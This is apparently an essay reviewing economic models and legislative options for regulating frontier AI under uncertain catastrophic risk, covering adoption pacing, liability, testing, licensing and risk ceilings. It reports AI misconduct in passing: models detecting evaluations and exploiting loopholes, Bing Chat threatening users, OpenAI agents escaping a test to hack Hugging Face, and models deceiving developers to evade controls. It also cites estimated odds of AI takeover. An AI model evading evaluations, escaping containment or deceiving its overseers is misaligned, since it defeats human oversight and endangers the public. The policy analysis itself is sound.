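where μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous and λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is. The chance that the sector could not switch back is η, and *K* is the discounted loss from being stuck with the harmful technology.

In one numerical example, μ, the probability that the technology can cause a disaster, starts at 20 percent. If a disaster is possible, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and yearly damages range from one to five times a sector's output. μ falls to 8.4 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to 3.3 percent after 40. Adoption should begin slowly and then accelerate. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years.

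If the new technology instead grows by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth makes the technology more valuable, but it also makes a disaster more damaging, because the harm grows with the technology's capabilities. And when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years of delay lose only a small share of them. Faster growth justifies slower adoption only when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. With smaller damages, it justifies faster adoption.

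The 40- and 60-year figures are not forecasts for AI. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so people lose almost nothing by waiting in the early years. But people who already save hours a week with AI would lose something immediately.

A more serious weakness is that μ falls at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They accept that early use might teach people more, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Laboratory evidence on AI may also be becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

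The case for some restraint doesn't depend on the exact number of years. Companies bear only part of the damage they cause, so in the model they adopt the technology too quickly. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A government could improve on this by letting the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and making the others wait.

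### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces the assumption that people learn simply because time passes with one in which they learn by using AI. The model has two periods, and the chance of discovering in the first period that AI is harmful equals AI use in that period as a share of full-scale use. Wider use is therefore more likely to reveal harm early.

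Let *b* be the benefit per period at full scale, *d* the damage per period if AI is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and δ the weight of the second period relative to the first. Without learning, society should adopt AI if μ is below *b*/*d*. If people learn by using AI and can later abandon it, society should adopt it fully as long as

μ < (1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*)

Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the model's payoffs require a plus. With a benefit of 10, a damage of 100 and a δ of 0.9, the acceptable probability rises from 10 to 17.4 percent. Society accepts an expected loss in the first period because it learns whether to continue in the second.

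When adoption is irreversible, learning makes both optimists and pessimists more moderate. An optimist here is someone who expects AI's benefits to exceed its damage. With the same figures, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 8 percent would adopt AI fully if there were nothing to learn, but should start at about 65 percent of full scale if use teaches something about the risk. A planner who puts the chance at 11 percent would reject AI if there were nothing to learn, but should start at about 44 percent if there is. The table shows how learning changes adoption in the first period.

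| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, often faster for pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Gans gives good reasons to think that laboratories will miss some harms. A new social media algorithm may look innocuous in a short test and change people's behaviour only after millions have used it. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find the harms while they can still limit the damage.

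This is persuasive for the harms Gans mainly has in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, because governments can respond to them afterwards. It does not extend to extinction, after which nobody could use the lesson. Even in the reversible version of the model, raising the damage from 100 to a million lowers the acceptable probability to about 1 in 53,000. Learning still nearly doubles the probability society should accept, but from only 1 in 100,000.

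### A limit on speed

So far we have assumed that the regulator knows as much as everyone else. In practice, a developer usually knows more than the regulator about its own system and gains more from going ahead. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask what a regulator should do when it doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how fast. They use maximin, looking for the policy with the best worst-case guarantee over what the developer might learn.

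The proposed solution is a fixed fee and a hard quota. Below the quota, the developer can experiment without paying more, so it has a strong reason to stop if it discovers a danger. It cannot exceed the quota, however confident it becomes.

The quota protects society against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a technology's main danger is a rare disaster. As long as none occurs, the developer grows slightly more confident, just enough to justify the next step. A regulator with the same beliefs would already have stopped, because it also cares about harm to everyone else. A tax on each further step may not be enough, since the developer's confidence can grow enough to offset it, and in the worst case society's losses are unlimited. If the regulator learns too, it should raise or lower the quota as its own beliefs change.

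In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people can learn both by waiting and by scaling up the technology. The two can depend on each other, for example when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for several years. In their model, the best policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a developer may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives, and can allow faster growth after good news or stop growth after bad news.

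The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it were in charge of the technology and had only its own information. A developer that knows nothing more will go as fast as the cap allows, and society gets what the regulator could have achieved directly. A developer that goes more slowly may have learned something bad, or may want to be able to stop later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, on average, this caution never leaves society worse off than if the regulator had been in charge. They also prove that, when technology advances in a finite number of steps, any other policy that offers this guarantee would at some point give the regulator a reason to replace it.

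The regulator might also use the time to make the technology safer, as in Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit still gives the best guarantee in that case, though the regulator has to recalculate the cap.

The guarantee covers only uncertainty about what the developer knows and wants. The regulator still calculates the cap from an initial probability that the technology is harmful. Officials who start from different probabilities will set different caps, and the theorem does not determine which is right. The theorem also assumes a single developer, which leaves out rivals who might overtake a company that obeys the limit. It further assumes that the regulator can observe the scale of the technology and enforce the cap perfectly. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to monitor and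 enforce them.

They are less cautious about the present than their theorem might suggest. They write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. But in their earlier paper, going without a disaster is what produces weak optimism, and a few safe years are weak evidence against rare catastrophes.

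### The dispute over evidence-based policy

A government also has to decide how strong the evidence must be before it acts. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, he wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt policies that are hard to reverse. They called for more testing, monitoring and incident reporting, and for research on marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology.

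Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. Developers hold much of it and have little reason to share it. Microsoft fixed the problems after its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also find it easier to measure how well a model does on a standard test than how it changes society. And some failures have no precedent to study. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it exploded, and those successes led engineers to neglect warnings.

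Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have long used demands for proof to delay regulation. They compare a 2024 letter on AI regulation with 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and the wording is very similar. A former head of research at British American Tobacco later concluded that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

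The comparison with tobacco is a good reason to be suspicious of people who ask for proof, but it does not show that they are wrong. By 1965 large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the industry was disputing that evidence. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of Bommasani's group had industry ties that the 2024 article did not disclose. It should have disclosed them, but the ties don't refute its argument.

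Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to act now on a process rule that would produce the missing knowledge.

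There is much less disagreement about whether to gather more evidence. Bommasani and several co-authors have since recommended that governments speed up the production of evidence, for instance by encouraging tests before release and protecting independent researchers from legal action. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends "evidence-generating policy" because current evidence is so limited.

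There is still no shared answer to what governments should do about a catastrophe that might happen before the evidence arrives. A developer could comply with every reporting duty and still release a model that causes one. So if the harm is irreversible and could come suddenly, process rules are not enough, and the regulator also needs to temporarily limit what developers may do.

### Rules that produce evidence

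Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process regulation. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, commission independent risk assessments, monitor how people use the models and report serious incidents. They could also protect employees who report violations. In February 2025, only the EU, among the seven jurisdictions the researchers compared, had enacted a duty to report incidents.

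Making risk documentation compulsory matters because companies can lose lawsuits over dangers they have written down. One legal guide warns that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design flaw may later implicate the company. Unless the law requires a record, a company's lawyers may find it safest to keep none. A legal duty makes failing to keep a record the problem, and it lets courts compare a developer's precautions with those of its competitors.

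Casper and colleagues think the burden is light compared with that of substantive rules, partly because leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. The burden is probably light for a large company, but a small one might struggle to pay for an independent assessment, so it makes sense to limit the most expensive duties to developers of the most advanced models. Another worry is that the information will lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that evidence-based policy is meant to work this way.

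Reporting duties should cover how much people use a system as well as how many times it fails, because incident counts alone can make a system look worse even when its failure rate is falling. Suppose a developer reports 40 serious incidents one year and 80 the next, while use rises from 10 million tasks to 40 million. The rate has fallen from four incidents per million tasks to two.

Staged release produces evidence by giving more people access to a model only after each stage goes well. Suppose 1,000 approved customers each use a model 100 times without a serious failure. By the rule of three, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 33,000. If the developer opens the model to a million people who each use it 100 times, that rate would still allow about 3,000 serious failures. An intermediate stage of 30,000 customers would lower that limit to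 about 100, if it also passed without a serious failure and its users behaved like the later ones.

That condition is hard to meet if the early customers are all trusted cyber defenders, because they are unlikely to misuse the model. The regulator can partly make up for this by paying experts to attack the safeguards during the early stages. It should also make each stage long enough for slow harms to appear, and decide beforehand which results would stop the expansion. Otherwise the developer may treat every month without an incident as permission to continue.

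If a system could escape as soon as anyone runs it, developers have to get evidence about it from weaker models and from tests in isolation before release. OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test in July 2026, so developers also need evidence that the isolation works before testing a more dangerous system inside it.

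## Choosing the kind of guardrail

A regulator that decides to act before the evidence is complete still has to choose what kind of guardrail to use. It could make developers publish information about their models, have outsiders test them, or require a licence. It could make developers pay for the harm they cause, forbid particular uses, or slow the whole field down. It could also leave developers alone and strengthen the hospitals, banks and power grids that a dangerous model might damage. Most laws and bills mix several of these options, but they are easier to judge one at a time. They differ greatly in how much the regulator needs to know and in how much damage they do if it has misjudged the risk.

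### Disclosure and incident reports

Under a disclosure law, developers can build and release what they like as long as they report on it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who warn of dangers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced this approach partly to the controversy over SB 1047, a bill Governor Newsom vetoed, after which state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

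A legislature can write such a law without knowing how large the risk is, but it must decide what counts as an incident, which is difficult. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with an early federal draft. The state laws generally count an incident only if it causes death, injury or loss of property, but they include cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. The federal draft required no harm but left out deception. A definition that covered both deception and harmless near misses would give a regulator more warnings to learn from.

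If the risk proves small, disclosure will have required little more than paperwork, and a legislature can easily repeal it. But disclosure alone protects people poorly if the risk is large, because a developer can describe a danger accurately and release the model anyway. Fines under SB 53 are capped at $1 million per violation, which a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice.

### Outside testing

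Outside testing shows whether a developer's reports are true. Two bills in Congress, FRONTIER and MONITOR, would rely on independent verification organisations. Hashim and colleagues describe a third, the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies or their customers use them.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI. He would prefer a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The small number of developers weakens the case for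 a market, because a verifier that upset one of them could lose a large share of its possible business.

Government testing is limited by the capacity of the agency that does it. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and a team of testers needs six weeks for each model. One team could test eight or nine of the twenty models. The agency would have to hire more teams, delay releases, or let some models through untested.

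Also, tests protect people only if someone has to act on a bad result. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked for mandatory independent audits. They also wanted the government to set binding safety standards, since companies have so far written their own. To set such standards, a regulator has to know which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, which is much more than it needs to know to require disclosure. If the risk is small, the downside is some fees and a few weeks' delay.

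### Licences and limits on use

Under a licensing system, a developer may not proceed until an official approves. MONITOR would require approval before the release of any advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. OpenAI had already advocated licensing powerful models in 2023.

If dangerous models are rare, licensing can block more harmless models than dangerous ones. Suppose tests catch 90 percent of dangerous models but also fail 10 percent of harmless ones. If one model in 20 is dangerous, an agency that receives 200 applications would refuse 9 of the 10 dangerous models and 19 of the 190 harmless ones, so two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. If only one model in 200 is dangerous, 96 percent of its refusals would be mistakes. A regulator might still accept these mistakes to prevent a catastrophe, but it would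 have to decide how much evidence of safety to require, and there is no agreed standard for that.

A licence to release a model also comes too late if the model can do harm while it is still on the developer's computers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial release. He also says officials should follow a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. An agency can later approve a model it refused, but the licensing system itself is harder to undo because companies that already hold licences may want to keep it.

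Limits on use restrict what people do with a model rather than the model itself. The EU AI Act has banned a few practices since February 2025, including some kinds of social scoring. The EU has postponed the Act's duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, to 2027 and 2028. Besides limiting use, the Act has placed duties directly on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

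Regulators can often use observed harm to decide how to limit the use of AI. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, US regulators introduced circuit breakers that interrupt trading when prices move too far. Such rules are easy to repeal and, if they are narrow, impose little burden. They offer almost no protection against a terrorist, who will ignore them, or against a model that has escaped its developer's control.

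### Limits on pace

A regulator who cannot tell which models will be dangerous can slow the development of all of them. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require developers to keep the growth of their models' abilities, or of inputs such as computing power, within set limits. The center could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

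Amodei's November plan has a similar aim. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He now proposes a waiting period during which a developer may not use a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people. The period would last 60 to 90 days, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

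A fixed wait between model generations slows a runaway process much more than it slows gradual progress. Suppose each generation takes 120 days to build, and developers cannot start on the next one during a 75-day wait. The wait would cut the number of generations per year from about 3 to 1.9. If AI reduced the building time to 10 days, the same wait would cut the number from about 36 to 4.3. In practice the effect would be smaller, because developers could keep working with their older models during the wait.

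Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of 14 days. In the example with 10-day generations, that would still allow about 15 generations a year. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Few companies will give up such a lead for long if their rivals do not, which is a strong reason to limit the pace by law.

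Limits on pace give people more time to deal with every danger, including those that nobody has thought of. This is an advantage over tests, but if the risk is small, the limits delay every benefit of stronger models for no good reason. To set the limit, a regulator has to judge how fast safety work can go and measure progress in AI. It can then revise the limit as evidence arrives, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit. It can also lift the limit in a day, but that doesn't recover the lost time, and developers who stockpiled chips while it was in force might then advance suddenly.

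In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that people can build it safely. If they can't, slowing down may only postpone the harm.

### Prices and quantities

Economists would describe liability as a way to price danger, and a compulsory test or a cap on computing power as a way to fix a quantity. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two approaches. If a regulator knew all the costs and benefits, it could get the same result either way. The choice matters because the companies know their costs and the regulator does not.

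Take the number of weeks that a developer tests a model before release. Let γ be the rate at which the cost of an extra week rises as testing goes on, and β the rate at which its benefit falls. Let σ² be the variance of the regulator's error about the cost. The average advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is then

σ²(γ − β) / (2γ²)

A price is therefore better if the cost curve is steeper than the benefit curve, and a fixed quantity is better if the benefit curve is steeper.

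Suppose the regulator expects the weekly cost of testing to reach $100 million by the tenth week and keep rising by $10 million each week. The true cost may be $40 million a week higher or lower, with equal probability. The benefit of testing is also $100 million a week at that point, so ten weeks looks best. The regulator can order ten weeks of testing, or it can set a long testing programme and charge developers $100 million for each week they skip. Under the charge, a developer with high costs would test for six weeks and one with low costs for 14.

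| How fast the benefit of testing falls | Better choice | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million per week | Charge | $72 million |
| $40 million per week | Order | $240 million |

Letting the developer with high costs test less is efficient when the benefit is nearly flat. When the benefit is steep, that developer saves $480 million by skipping four weeks of testing, but society loses $720 million of safety.

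The formula does not include uncertainty about the benefit. If a regulator misjudges the size of the risk, the charge and the order are wrong by the same amount, provided the error is unrelated to the developer's costs. Not knowing the size of the risk is therefore no reason to prefer hard limits to liability. A better reason is that the harm may rise very steeply once safety falls below a certain level. For example, containment of a dangerous model either holds or fails, and almost all the value comes from the last bit of work that makes it hold.

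But the case for a hard limit depends on someone knowing roughly where that level is. If containment might need anywhere from 2 to 40 weeks of work, the expected benefit is spread across that whole range, and the case for requiring exactly ten weeks is weaker. Weitzman's result therefore supports hard limits for dangers that rise sharply at a known point, and prices for harms that grow gradually, such as mistakes in summaries or translations.

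One advantage of liability over the charge in Weitzman's model is that the regulator doesn't have to set the amount. Courts base damages on the harm that happens, so a developer who privately knows that its model is dangerous expects to pay more, and has a reason to be careful even if no official suspects anything.

### When a developer cannot pay

This advantage disappears when the damage is greater than the developer's wealth. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. If a precaution lowers the probability of a harm by Δ*p*, and the harm would cost *L*, the precaution is worth Δ*p* × *L* to society. To a company that can pay at most *W*, it is worth only

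Δ*p* × min(*L*, *W*)

Liability gives a company no reason to prevent losses beyond what it can pay. Suppose a catastrophe kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the loss is $10 trillion. A precaution that makes the catastrophe less likely by 1 in 1,000 is worth $10 billion to society, but only $1 billion to a company that could pay $1 trillion, so the company would refuse to spend $2 billion on it. A start-up with $100 million could pay only 1/100,000 of the loss, so liability deters the poorest developers least. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or pay, so the expected payment is zero. A permanent loss of human control could have much the same effect.

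The rule for deciding who pays for harm matters too. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI regulations should not protect them from lawsuits. Under this rule, a careful developer might owe nothing even if its model escaped. The SAFE AI Act seems to reach further, since it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would be an improvement where nobody yet knows what reasonable care is. Another House draft, from October, would make it easier to sue AI developers for harm, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

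Governments can make developers buy insurance, so that there is more money to pay victims. No insurer could pay $10 trillion, but if the start-up had to carry $10 billion of cover, victims could recover 1/1,000 of the loss instead of 1/100,000. Insurers might also inspect safeguards and charge careless developers more. They have no better data on AI catastrophes than anyone else, but unlike people who answer surveys, they lose money if they underestimate the risk. The United States has long required nuclear operators to carry insurance, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps their liability for a major accident.

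The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Suppose there would be 100 small incidents for every $10 trillion catastrophe, and the developer could pay only $1 trillion. Courts could add $90 billion to the damages in each small case to cover the missing $9 trillion. The developer would then face the full expected cost in advance, as long as it could pay those awards. The remedy suits dangers that cause smaller incidents first, but it fails for a catastrophe that no smaller incident precedes.

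Amodei and Mowshowitz, who agree on little else about AI's dangers, both think liability must remain but cannot ensure safety alone. They seem right, because a compulsory safety minimum deals with losses that nobody could pay for, and liability gives developers a reason to exceed it.

### Resilience and its limits

Resilience means that society can absorb harm and recover from it, whoever caused it. Hospitals can keep backups that work without a network, utilities can fix software flaws faster, and health agencies can watch for new diseases. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose using extinction probabilities in policy, made the best-known case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as slowly.

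"AI as Normal Technology" separates progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slower where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of development, because it was unsafe to let them learn from crashes.

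If AI spreads this slowly, people have time to notice harms and respond to them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that governments must regulate new uses in which mistakes have serious consequences. But they object to drastic measures meant to control superintelligence, because they believe those measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems.

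They also doubt that developers can build enough safety into the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a salesperson or a fraudster, so they would put the main defences outside the model, for instance in email filters. This argument is convincing for fraud, and it also applies to software flaws, which defenders can repair whichever model an attacker used to find them.

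One weakness in the argument is that the slow spread of AI in medicine is little evidence that misuse will be slow as well. Hospitals adopt AI slowly because mistakes would have serious consequences for them. An attacker needs nobody's approval and may not mind if an attempt fails.

Some harms also leave no time to adapt. If an engineered disease began with one case and doubled every three days, the number of cases would pass the world's population in about 100 days. The spread would actually slow as people stayed at home or had already caught it, but no manufacturer has ever developed a vaccine against a new disease and had it approved in 100 days. Resilience could still save many lives if governments stockpiled masks and improved indoor air beforehand. They would have to spend the money before knowing whether the threat was real, so this kind of resilience requires the same foresight as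 regulation.

Preparation can't help people recover from extinction, or perhaps from a permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor reject scenarios in which AI suddenly takes off, and would answer that both benefits and risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. But OpenAI's agents had not reached any customer when they broke out of a test in July to hack Hugging Face. That incident makes the claim about development harder to rely on, though it doesn't prove that a takeoff is coming.

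### The guardrails compared

The last column shows the main examples as of December 2026. The entries on cost and protection are judgements and depend on how strictly a government enforces each rule.

| Guardrail | What the regulator must know | Cost if the risk is small | Protection if it is large | How easily undone | Rules and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Whom to cover, and what counts as an incident | Low: paperwork | Weak on its own | Easily | SB 53, EU AI Act, FRONTIER, SAFE AI, Amodei's plan |
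| Outside testing | Which abilities are dangerous, and how to measure them | Moderate: fees and short delays | Good against known dangers, if officials act on the results | Easily | FRONTIER, MONITOR, SAFE AI, Amodei's plan |
| Licences or powers to block | How much evidence of safety is enough | High for licences, lower for a rarely used power | Strong, if officials stop the right models | One decision easily, a whole system less so | Licences: MONITOR. Powers to block: FRONTIER, SAFE AI, Amodei's plan |
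| Liability and insurance | Little beforehand, but courts must trace the harm | Low to moderate: premiums and lawsuits | Weak above what developers and insurers can pay | Easily, for future harm | SAFE AI, and existing law, which Amodei would keep |
| Limits on use | Which uses do harm | Low if narrow | Weak against criminals and escaped models | Easily | EU AI Act |
| Limits on pace or computing power | How fast safety work can keep up | High: all advances come later | Strong while everyone complies | Quickly, but the lost time is gone | SAFE AI, Amodei's plan |
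| Resilience | Which systems are fragile | Low, since much of it is useful anyway | Good if people can recover, poor otherwise | Spending can stop at any time | Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal |

A regulator that doesn't know the size of the risk can begin with disclosure, narrow limits on use, and resilience. These impose little burden if the fears are wrong, and disclosure helps the regulator learn how large the risk is. Testing the few strongest models also seems justified across most of the range of expert forecasts. Licences and limits on the pace of development are harder to decide on, because they offer the most protection if the risk is large but impose the most unnecessary burden if it is small. A government can reduce this burden by passing the law in advance and using the powers only when a model gives cause for alarm.

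It should also judge each guardrail by what it adds to the others. Suppose testing costs the United States $1 billion a year, and a full licensing system that includes the same tests costs $10 billion. On the earlier figures, testing is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million. Licensing costs $9 billion more, so to be worthwhile it must cut the chance by a further 1 in 380,000 or so. The licences would add almost nothing if officials would block the same dangerous models with an emergency power.

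### Laws and bills in December 2026

SB 53 and parts of the EU AI Act are in force, but none of the three bills in Congress is law. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July (Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). FAI, a technology policy group that praised the bill, said the original would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

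MONITOR is Senator Adam Schiff's bill. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft and is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents it as a minimum that states could exceed, with civil penalties for violations. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, and the best public models would go from 27-hour tasks to tasks of about 860 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work.

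Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Speaking to Stanton, Steven Cohen of Columbia University said he expects President Trump to veto any regulation of AI, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan said she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate.

Amodei's plan is only an outline for legislation. Besides the powers to block models and the waiting period, it would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally. Evaluators inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access", and legislation would moderate the pace of the whole industry. Amodei argues that voluntary promises are not enough because a single company that breaks them could endanger the public.

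His own company has not always asked for as much. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for officials to have the power to stop or discourage the release of any model with a significant catastrophic risk. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to compare the November plan with whatever text the company supports next.

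David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his explanation: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He thinks such rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

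The point about fixed costs is sound, and small firms face the same problem under the EU AI Act. If evaluators, audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 million in revenue, the level above which the early federal draft applied, would spend 40 percent of its revenue on them. Legislators can reduce the problem by making duties depend on size, as the original FRONTIER Act did, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic proposes in its policy framework that an agency review at least once a year which developers the rules should cover.

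Sacks's objection is weaker against Amodei's plan than against a licence for every model, because the plan concerns frontier models and few start-ups train those. But the plan would exempt smaller models, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Evaluators embedded at five large companies would do nothing about a dangerous model that people run on their own computers. Once such a model is public, a government has to rely on resilience and on limits on the model's use.

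## Setting the limit: risk ceilings, capability thresholds and deadlines

A regulator that has chosen a guardrail still needs a numerical limit. A power to block models is of little use until officials know how much danger justifies using it, and a testing law has to specify which results count as a failure. Legislators can write the limit as a risk ceiling, which caps the probability that a developer causes a catastrophe in a given month or year. They can instead set a capability threshold, a measured level of AI ability at which stated safeguards become compulsory. Or they can limit the speed of development directly, for example by restricting the computing power used to build stronger models. They may also want a deadline, so that the guardrail can hold development back only for a fixed period.

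### Risk limits for planes and reactors

Regulators already set numerical limits for other dangerous technologies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of each kind of fault that would bring down an aircraft.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) gives the best-known figure for AI, an example cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. An aircraft that flew for a whole month at the FAA's limit would have about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of a catastrophic fault. The AI cap is therefore roughly 14,000 times as permissive, for a much worse outcome. If an AI catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, one company at the cap would cause an expected 80 million deaths a month.

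Risk accumulates, so the cap allows a great deal of it over longer periods. The last column is for three companies, assuming that each runs at the cap and that their risks are independent.

| Period | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 3% |
| 1 year | 11% | 30% |
| 18 months | 17% | 42% |
| 30 months | 26% | 60% |

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, admits that the threshold is in one sense enormously high. It based the number on what the United States could achieve on its own, not on what people should accept. As an example, it supposes that developers going at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outdoes the top experts at virtually all mental work. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period at 75 percent, and guesses that careful regulation could cut this to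 about 40 percent while keeping the US ahead of China. Spread over 18 months and three companies, 40 percent comes to about 1 percent per company per month. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the same total risk would come to only about 0.6 percent.

People should not necessarily accept a limit just because developers can meet it. In Jones's model with logarithmic utility, society should never run an AI with an extinction risk above 1.67 percent a year, and a single company at the cap would exceed that within two months. Anyone who accepts Jones's assumptions should conclude that nobody should build these systems yet. The AI Futures Project would tighten the cap if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up.

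### Estimating a monthly probability

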